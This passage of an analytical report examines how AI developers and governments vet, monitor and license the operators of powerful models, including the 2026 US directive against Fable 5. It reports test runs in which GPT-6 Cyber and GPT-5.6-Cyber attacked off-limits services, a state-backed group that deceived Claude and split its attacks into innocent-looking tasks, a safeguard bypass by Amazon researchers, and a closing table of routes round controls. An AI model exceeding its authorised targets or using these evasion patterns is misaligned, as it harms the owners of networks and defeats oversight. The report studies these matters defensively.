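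Some requirements do apply inside the customer's organisation. Glasswing's new members had to meet security standards before they got access to the model. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires phishing-resistant logins and controlled credentials, according to Punto Informatico. These rules make it harder for an outsider to steal access, but they do less to stop an authorised employee from giving an agent a careless instruction.

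A developer can also train the model to stay within the limits it is given. OpenAI tested this by giving GPT-6 Cyber a difficult task in the presence of services that were easy to break into but off-limits. Without safety instructions, the model attacked one of these services in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

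This is a large improvement, but zero observed violations don't mean that the risk is zero. A rate of 0.07% requires at least about 1,300 runs. If the second test had the same number $n$ and the runs were independent, the highest true rate still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, would be roughly

$$\frac{3}{n} \approx \frac{3}{1{,}300} \approx 0.23\%.$$

A customer that runs an agent 10,000 times a month could then still see up to about 23 violations. The test is also OpenAI's own, and real networks contain opportunities for violations that its designers didn't think of.

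When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group, it also began opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to a larger one, everyone in Daybreak Red. The older model went out of bounds in about one in 18 runs when it had no safety instructions, so safety depends heavily on whether customers write good instructions and isolate the agent properly.

The number of people who depend on a customer's precautions is also growing. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI has given access to partners such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, which will use its cyber models to protect their own clients. This could help small hospitals, but one badly supervised AI agent at a security firm could also harm many of them, and OpenAI has not vetted or advised any of these hospitals.

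## What does monitoring use add, and what does it miss?

Verification checks customers when they apply, but an account may later pass to someone else, a company may hire new staff, or an honest user may turn malicious. Monitoring use can catch these changes. It also gives better evidence of intent than any document, since someone who wants help building a weapon eventually has to ask for it.

Stolen accounts are the clearest case for monitoring use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacker switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Stricter vetting wouldn't have helped, because the owners were legitimate customers and the only sign of misuse was how their keys were being used.

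### From log to ban

To monitor use, the developer has to log what each account asks, what the model answers and when. It then has to pick out anything suspicious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists three ways to do this: classifiers that score how likely an exchange is to be harmful, measurements of the model's internal activity, and staff who read the model's output.

Monitoring can use the same classifiers that filter requests, but a filter has to block or allow an answer at once. With monitoring, the developer can let a doubtful request through and wait for more evidence. Attackers are rare, so most alarms are false, and waiting spares many legitimate users a refusal. However, an attacker may get some harmful answers before anyone steps in.

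Next, investigators link sessions and accounts that seem to belong together. Anthropic traced the logins on one account to relay servers that a banned group of fake accounts had also used. Evidence from outside the service can help too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank with an index of national "sovereignty" favorable to Russia.

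People then review the case, because software can't easily judge whether a pattern has an innocent explanation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Reviewers kept investigating after the block because they were concerned that a military institute was to carry out the work. They found a platform that sent requests through computers in the United States for dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

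The developer can respond with a warning, a restriction, a ban or a report to the authorities. DeepMind's paper suggests restricting users who often set off the monitors. In the serious cases they publish, developers usually ban every account they can link to the operation and, where appropriate, inform other companies and governments. A customer whose key was stolen needs a new key instead of a ban, which is another reason for a person to review the case before the software acts.

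### A plan that no single answer contains

A tool AI doesn't carry goals from one request to the next, so inspecting the model won't reveal a plan that spans many requests. That plan is in the operator's head, notes or software. If the operator shares it with nobody, the developer's log may be the only other place where its steps appear together.

Anthropic found weapons engineers in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They had divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours they asked Claude what had gone wrong. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request was ordinary, but together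 they formed a scheme to get European goods past export controls.

A simple calculation shows why linking matters so much. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers make a certain kind of request three times as often as other people. One such request raises the chance that the account is malicious from 0.01% to about 0.03%. Ten of them, if each is independent evidence, raise the odds to

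$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 3^{10} \approx 5.9,$$

or about 86%. If the attacker spreads the ten requests over ten accounts that nobody connects, each account stays at 0.03%.

In practice, though, one user's requests tend to be related. A vaccine researcher who asks one question about viral surface proteins will probably ask many more, so ten such questions are little more evidence of harmful intent than one. More requests strengthen the evidence only if together they fit a harmful project better than a harmless one. A request for guidance software followed by questions about a failed rocket meets that test, but biology requests often don't. Anthropic read weeks of one scientist's exchanges about adapting bird flu to mammals and still doesn't claim that the scientist, or any other in its biology cases, intended harm.

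Researchers sometimes don't know what their work will be used for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A perfect record of their questions would have shown what they were working on but not what their superiors meant to do with it.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

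Monitoring's best-documented success came only after the misuse had begun. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the group's software, running outside the model, kept track of each attack and split it into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The group also told Claude that its members worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Although Claude was acting as an agent, the group had hidden the plan from it much as an operator could hide one from a tool.

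The deception worked until the persistence of the activity set off an alarm. At its peak the group was making several requests a second, which no human security tester could do by hand. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told the U.S. House (2025) that the alarm was automated and that staff investigated immediately. The alarm came within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. The attackers may therefore have kept some access for over three weeks, and longer if there was earlier activity that Anthropic didn't identify.

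By then the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Claude had searched databases and extracted passwords and other sensitive data for the group. Anthropic also found signs that the group had already given other teams access to the breached networks. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not remove any back doors in those networks, so warning the victims may have mattered more than the bans.

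It is harder to say what monitoring prevented. Most of the break-ins failed, but Anthropic doesn't credit its monitoring for that, and Claude hindered the attackers by inventing passwords that didn't work. The bans did stop the group from using those accounts against more targets. Anthropic also passed technical details of the attack to other developers so they could look for the same group.

Attacks have since become faster. In one case Anthropic published in 2026, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that starts within two weeks is useful against a long campaign, but it would have been too late for that company.

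### What the misuse reports count

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of them and the harm that bans came too late to prevent.

| Operation | Scale that Anthropic reports | What the bans could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | The theft of hundreds of gigabytes of data |
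| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Three rocket and missile programmes | A simulation toolkit that works without Claude |
| Dating apps with AI personas posing as people | About 4,700 personas and at least 25,000 users in two weeks | Money that users had already spent |
| Copying of Claude's abilities, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July | Training of Alibaba's Qwen models on Claude's reasoning |

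OpenAI's figures are less detailed. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. In November 2026 the company said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for trying to copy its models, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The two numbers can't be compared, because one network may contain many accounts. OpenAI gave no number when it banned accounts behind two influence operations in October 2026, as reported in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operation from Iran had placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under invented names, the earliest in July 2025.

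Companies can count only the misuse they detect. A hundred bans might cover nearly all the attackers on a service or one in a hundred of them. If the number of bans doubles next year, misuse may have grown or detection may have improved. Companies also publish only some of the cases they find, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel.

The same uncertainty affects the most encouraging result in Anthropic's report. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that filters and vetting were working, that Mythos had few users, or that the people misusing it were good at hiding.

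Tips from outsiders show that some misuse escapes a developer's own monitoring, or at least that others notice it first. OpenAI started investigating a scam business in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A developer could estimate how much it misses by paying testers to run realistic misuse campaigns without warning its investigators, then measuring what share the investigators catch. DeepMind's paper recommends similar stress tests for misuse safeguards in general. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI would be much more informative if they included this detection rate.

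### What a provider cannot see

A company can link sessions only within its own traffic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for the real people the business also employed, and a third to make pictures. Each provider saw a fairly ordinary customer. Even Claude's instructions read like those of a normal role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed that the users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist.

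Resellers cause a different problem because they buy access and sell it on, so many people can be using one account. Anthropic found an account that sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used it to write a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. An investigator who treats such an account as one person won't be able to make sense of its activity. Finding out which messages came from the same customer may require records that only the reseller has.

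Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests or the answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can go back and read earlier requests if something later looks suspicious. The platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention contracts.

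Ordinary retention limits have a similar but milder effect. Under OpenAI's default 30-day limit, someone who asks one revealing question every two months might never have two of them in the log at once. A patient operator with a ten-year plan is therefore the hardest to catch, unless the company keeps flags or summaries after deleting the text.

A provider can't monitor a model that runs on the customer's own machines. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for attacking air defences, and connected that software to another model the researcher ran on an internal network. Anthropic could observe the work done with Claude, including when the default targets were changed to sites in Taiwan, but not what the researcher asked the other model.

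### Sharing between providers

Each company sees only part of an operation, so the natural remedy is for companies to combine what they know. Graham told the U.S. House that Anthropic already had agreements with other leading AI developers to exchange information about threats. He also asked for stronger channels between developers and the U.S. government, like those that exist for critical infrastructure.

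Companies mostly share technical indicators, such as the network addresses and web domains that an attacker uses. Another provider can search its own logs for them without seeing anybody's conversations. But the indicators go out of date when attackers change their equipment, and they can point to the wrong person if the attacker used a stolen key. Descriptions of behaviour stay useful for longer. A developer that knows how GTG-1002 divided up its attacks can look for the same method from a new address.

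In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with the affected developers and with governments, and worked with partners to take down the relay network, but the operator quickly returned. The operator also reprogrammed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Sharing findings can warn those companies, but it helps only if they are willing to act and have records to search.

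Wider sharing would also spread mistakes. Someone wrongly banned by one developer can usually go to another, but a shared blacklist could shut them out of every major model. Any such list would need a way to appeal and a rule that each company check the evidence itself. The companies also compete with each other, and Anthropic's reports include operations by rival AI developers, so an outside body might be a more trustworthy judge of disputed cases.

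Regulators don't yet seem ready for that role. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the European Union's AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, although the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it. They also argue that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents or step in when necessary. A regulator that receives a summary every six months could spot trends but couldn't stop a three-hour break-in.

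### A record of what people are thinking

The log that exposes a missile programme also contains every other user's questions. People use chatbots to draft research proposals, try out half-formed ideas and ask about their illnesses, so the log can reveal much more than a list of bank payments. Even people with secrets to protect can be open with a chatbot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose operators had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they thought about their own security. Users who know that somebody may read the log might stop asking about sensitive subjects, including legal ones.

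Anthropic's cases show how much a provider can learn by monitoring use. It identified two members of a hacking group as undergraduates in Hunan, and it knew that one had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some of the people whose data it saw had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, and that one of these customers exposed working passwords from several large companies in this way.

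Governments can benefit from such records. Graham called it "an enormous strategic advantage" that Chinese state hackers had to use American systems, because Anthropic could detect them and inform the US government. A foreign scientist with nothing to hide could reasonably see this as surveillance.

One reply to the privacy objection is that developers can analyse use in aggregate. Wybitul's estimate of how many Claude conversations concern biology, for example, doesn't require anyone to know who asked what. This works well for measuring trends, but to stop an attacker, the developer has to identify an account and usually read some of its conversations. Aggregate analysis can reduce how many conversations people read, but it can't replace reading them. Small groups are also easy to identify. A summary of 35 research projects may reveal the laboratory even without names.

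Limiting how long records are kept protects people better, because nobody can steal, misuse or demand a record that no longer exists. But it also erases evidence of plans that develop slowly, and attackers seek out services that keep no records. A developer could delete most conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for longer. Because most flags are false, the remaining records would mainly concern innocent people, especially those whose jobs involve asking about viruses or software flaws.

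Independent oversight would leave the records in place but restrict who may read them. An outside body could approve searches of named accounts, check afterwards whether staff had good reasons, and hear complaints. Prior approval would be slow during an attack, so urgent cases would need an exception, with a review soon afterwards. The body would also depend on the company to show it every search, and one set up under American law might do little for users abroad.

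The most sensible compromise is probably to retain more data on people who want more dangerous help. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require both trusted-user programmes and enough retained data to identify misuse. A virologist could accept longer retention as a condition of using the restricted model, while someone asking for a recipe would keep the shorter limit. This would protect most people's privacy but leave a large gap, because the misuse that Anthropic reported in 2026 took place on generally available models.

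## Should a state license the operators?

Developers run nearly all the controls described so far. A developer can close an attacker's account, but it can't inspect his office or keep him off a rival's service. A state could do both by requiring an operator licence for certain systems. Anyone who used such a system without a licence would break the law as well as a company's terms.

The phrase "AI licensing" is ambiguous, because a state can attach a licence to four different things.

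| Licence for | What the authority decides | Example from medicine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Whether a company may build or sell powerful models | A drug factory's licence | Who the customers are |
| The model | Whether this product is safe enough to release | Approval of a new drug | Which customers will misuse it |
| The use | Whether a particular activity may go ahead | Permission for a clinical trial | What else the applicant does with the same tool |
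| The person or organisation | Whether this operator may use this class of system | A doctor's licence to practise | What the holder does after getting it |

Medicine needs all four kinds of licence because a safe drug from a good factory can still kill someone if the wrong person prescribes it. With a tool AI, the main worry is the operator's aims, which licences for uses and for people address directly. A licence for the developer or the model addresses them only if the state makes customer checks a condition of the licence.

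### What a licence would demand

The United States already has rules of this kind for dangerous pathogens and explosives. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must register with the federal government, and its registration covers only named organisms, places and activities. Nearly everyone who acquires commercial explosives needs a federal licence or permit. The table lists the main requirements, with a possible version for AI.

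| | Pathogens | Explosives | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | An FBI check on each person with access | Background checks on managers and on employees who handle explosives | A registered organisation and checks on each named user |
| Training | Biosafety and security training, with yearly refreshers | Mostly left to the states | A course on isolating agents and staying within authorised targets |
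| Records | Stocks and access, kept for three years | Stocks and transactions, kept for five years | Who asked for what, and on which project |
| Inspection | Before registration and afterwards, sometimes unannounced | At least once every three years | Auditors who read logs and test the login controls |
| Revocation | Of the laboratory's registration or one person's access | Of the licence or permit | Loss of access at every provider |
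| Appeal | In writing, to the agency | A hearing, then the courts | An independent tribunal, then the courts |

Under a state licensing law, a hospital that wants its four security staff to write exploits with AI would apply once to a public authority, and any AI developer could look up the licence. If one of the four left, the hospital would tell the authority and that person would lose access everywhere.

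Licensing, like customer verification, doesn't establish intent. Officials check for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone didn't prove the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the job and training that a licensing authority looks for.

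### Where software is different

An inspector can count vials or sticks of dynamite and notice if some are missing. But a count won't reveal that an employee has copied an exploit written by an AI, because the original is still there. Revoking the operator's licence would not recover the copy.

Explosives also have few uses, so a permit shows roughly what the holder will do. But the same AI model can write an invoice or the code for an attack on a power grid. A licence for "using AI" would be far too broad, so the authority would have to license particular capabilities, which brings back the difficulty of separating them.

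Far more people use powerful AI models than handle dangerous pathogens. A few hundred US laboratories are registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens, whereas Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Many of them live abroad, where American inspectors have no authority.

A developer that hosts its model can supervise it constantly, whereas an explosives inspector may come once in three years. An operator licence would therefore work best for hosted models. The state would decide who qualifies, and the developer would do the daily checking.

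### An order that ruled out licensing

The United States moved some way towards controlling operators in 2026, though its government denied that it was licensing anything. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a voluntary process. The National Security Agency first uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

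Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. He also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so the order relied mainly on punishing malicious operators afterwards.

The 30-day review was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The trusted partners get the model only after the 30 days, so the public could wait considerably longer.

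A voluntary process can also miss the developers that most need reviewing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days isn't enough to find the risks.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order. Three days later, on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times (2026), the letter required a government licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export".

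Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the US government's directive, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer that day and announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

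The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

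On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to major new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly described the fortnight as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

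### About twenty approved customers

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, only to customers that the Trump administration had approved. There were roughly 20 of these customers, and OpenAI did not name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

OpenAI had not planned to restrict the release. It did so at the White House's request, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

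OpenAI could formally have refused. But two weeks earlier its chief rival had lost its best models within three days of launching them, so a request from the same government must have been hard to turn down. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this implicit threat turned a voluntary process into licensing.

The approved customers had exclusive access, but they still didn't hold licences in the sense of the pathogen rules. They had apparently met no published standard, and nobody has described any duties they took on or any appeal open to those left out.

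### A list and a framework nobody has published

By mid-July the approvals seemed to be becoming routine. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now choosing which companies could use the latest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's story. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, adds that the partner lists of both companies' cyber programmes now needed government approval, although the White House called participation voluntary.

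These accounts are partly compatible, because an official can help choose the early partners, as the June order provides, without formally approving the release. But a company that isn't chosen can't use the model in the meantime, whatever the government calls the procedure.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the list as perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and its headline suggests that applicants were confused about the programme.

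The administration finished the wider framework in August and didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Large companies had read it, but open-source developers largely had not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish it. A start-up can hardly prepare for a review whose rules only its larger competitors have seen. Open models fall outside the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

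Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its classified hacking test, developers could train their models to do badly on it and avoid the "covered" label. But that doesn't justify hiding who may apply for access, what they must show or who decides.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, discussed it in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has been testing American models before release.

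### Self-policing in the autumn

The administration then turned from customers to developers. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the companies volunteered to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, and submit to outside audits.

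On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton wants the government to be the "cop on the beat" and that his group is considering mandatory incident reports from AI developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The group has 120 days to report to Trump, until around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

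In November the Justice Department created a separate task force against criminals, fraudsters and foreign states that abuse American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Like the June order, it relies on prosecuting malicious operators. Nobody else needs permission under this approach, but prosecution comes after the harm and works poorly against people the United States can't arrest.

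The White House met the accord's signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments concerns who may use a model. The government still has a say over some users, because Anthropic reviews applicants for the top tier of its cyber programme with government officials.

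### A ban is only as precise as the identity check

The June directive is the best evidence so far of what happens when a state restricts who may use a mass-market AI. Everybody lost access, although Lutnick had barred only some people. Anthropic explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A provider can apply a rule about who may use its system only as precisely as it can tell its users apart. Suppose a service has 1,000 users and a new rule bars 400 of them. If the provider can't tell which 400, it can obey only by turning everyone away, including the 600 people whom the rule permits. If 450 of those 600 can prove their status, the provider can keep them, and the number wrongly excluded falls from 600 to 150.

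Better identity checks would have been of limited help. Anthropic had begun checking some users' documents in April, but a driving licence doesn't establish citizenship. A passport does, but ordinary US export rules count a foreigner with permanent residence as a US person, so relying on passports could still misclassify some users. With business customers, Anthropic may know the company but not which employee is using its models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) therefore advises companies to consider internal controls on the nationality of their AI users.

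The order in which the models came back fits this explanation. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 even though its safeguards are weaker. It went to a small number of organisations that the government could approve by name, whereas Fable 5 was open to anybody with an account. Lutnick also exempted the partners' foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer had to verify users' nationality, which it couldn't do, and could instead check whether they belonged to an approved organisation.

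If a state licensed operators, a developer could check a customer's licence number much more easily than their nationality or intentions. The developer would still have to trust each licensed organisation to control its own staff, and the state could bar one dangerous employee only if licences named individuals.

### The security case

Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This fear was reasonable, because Chinese state hackers had used Claude in 2025 and Anthropic itself had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) is sceptical of the directive's legal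 basis but accepts that the risk finding has factual support in the public record.

Speed also matters. If a bypass really had unlocked Mythos-level hacking for anyone with a Fable account, every day of delay would have given foreign services more time to use it. Officials couldn't know within hours how much the technique unlocked, and Congress had passed no law designed for the purpose.

That fear went well beyond the evidence that has since become public. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If that's right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did nothing to keep this particular ability from Chinese military intelligence. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but it reports that the Commerce Department's testing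 centre examined the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw any factual basis for the action. The government may have had classified evidence that he hadn't seen. But according to teiss, a security news site, a person close to Anthropic claimed that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch, which would mean that officials changed their minds within three days.

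### Law, process and evidence

The legal dispute begins with what counts as an export. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get them.

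The department has fairly regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the online legal journal Just Security. Using one for an AI service was new in several ways.

- Anthropic's customers only use the models remotely. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export.
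- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it.
- The regulation concerns military intelligence in specific countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner in the world.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Courts usually don't rule on orders that no longer apply, so now that the directive has been withdrawn, they may not decide whether it was lawful until the government issues a similar one.

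Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for the missing reasons on 18 June. The letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) contains twelve questions. The members asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria would restore access and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

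Kessler may be right about the procedure for a single letter, but that procedure would be a poor way to regulate an industry. One department could withdraw a product worldwide without any other agency checking its reasoning.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected to the approval of customers in similar terms: "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI complied but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Anthropic was more favourable to state power than Trahan or OpenAI. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. It also wanted the same rules for every frontier developer, which would keep it from being the only company restricted.

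Without published reasons, the directive was harder to trust, particularly since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Nobody has shown that Lutnick was retaliating, but he gave outsiders no way to rule it out. A public standard would have protected both Anthropic and the government, which would have been less open to that suspicion. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes these events as quietly moving decisions about access out of open politics.

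### Do other governments license users?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and China don't appear to require a general licence for using AI.

The EU's AI Act puts some duties on "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI professionally. Those that use high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs. The act also bans certain uses, including some kinds of social scoring. But a firm that meets its duties doesn't need permission to start using AI.

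Britain has no general AI statute. Someone who uses an AI to break into a network there commits the same offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 as someone who does it by hand.

China goes furthest in identifying users. Its rules on synthetic media require providers to verify people's real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity card. Providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. Permission therefore applies to the provider and its service, and users need no qualification beyond a verified identity.

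### A licence for the few

There is a reasonable case for licensing operators of the most dangerous capabilities, but hardly any for licensing users of ordinary models. A state can check criminal records, punish false statements and revoke a license at every provider at once. Unlike a provider, it doesn't lose revenue when it rejects an applicant. These advantages matter most when providers switch off filters so that users can simulate attacks on networks or do detailed work with dangerous viruses.

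Even that narrower group could number in the hundreds of thousands, based on Anthropic's estimate of who will need the most advanced cyber tools. If 300,000 applied and each application took ten hours to review, the first round would take 3 million hours, or about 1,700 officials working for a year. Renewing the licences every three years would occupy more than 500 officials full time. Reviews might be quicker for well-known companies, but an authority with 50 staff would either take decades to get through the applications or approve almost everybody.

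The state would therefore have to license a much smaller group and leave the broad defensive tiers to the developers. It could start with the people who want help running complete attacks and the laboratories that already need a permit for the pathogens they study. A license would add little burden for those laboratories, because officials have already checked their staff and inspected their buildings.

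Licensing operators in the United States would take an act of Congress. A mandatory permit scheme without plausible support in statute would quickly fail in the courts, according to Just Security. Unlike a permit for dynamite, a licence that restricts who may ask an AI certain questions could be challenged on free-speech grounds even if a statute authorised it. Congress could reduce that risk by defining the licensed capabilities narrowly, but it would have to update the definition often, because a capability that only one model has this year may be in a dozen next year. Requiring a licence to use it would then burden people who obey the law without keeping the capability from anyone else.

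## How can the controls be got round, and how much time do they buy?

Controls on operators work only on people who have to deal with a gatekeeper. Some people deceive the gatekeeper or use an approved customer's access, while others find a model the gatekeeper doesn't control. The table groups the main ways round the controls by what each one defeats.

| Route | What it defeats | What can still help |
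|---|---|---|
| False or borrowed identity | Customer verification | Monitoring and bans |
| Resold access | The link between an account and a person | Monitoring across accounts |
| Staff or contractors of a trusted organisation | Vetting of the organisation | Checks on each named user |
| Bypassed safeguards | Filters and refusals | Monitoring and bans |
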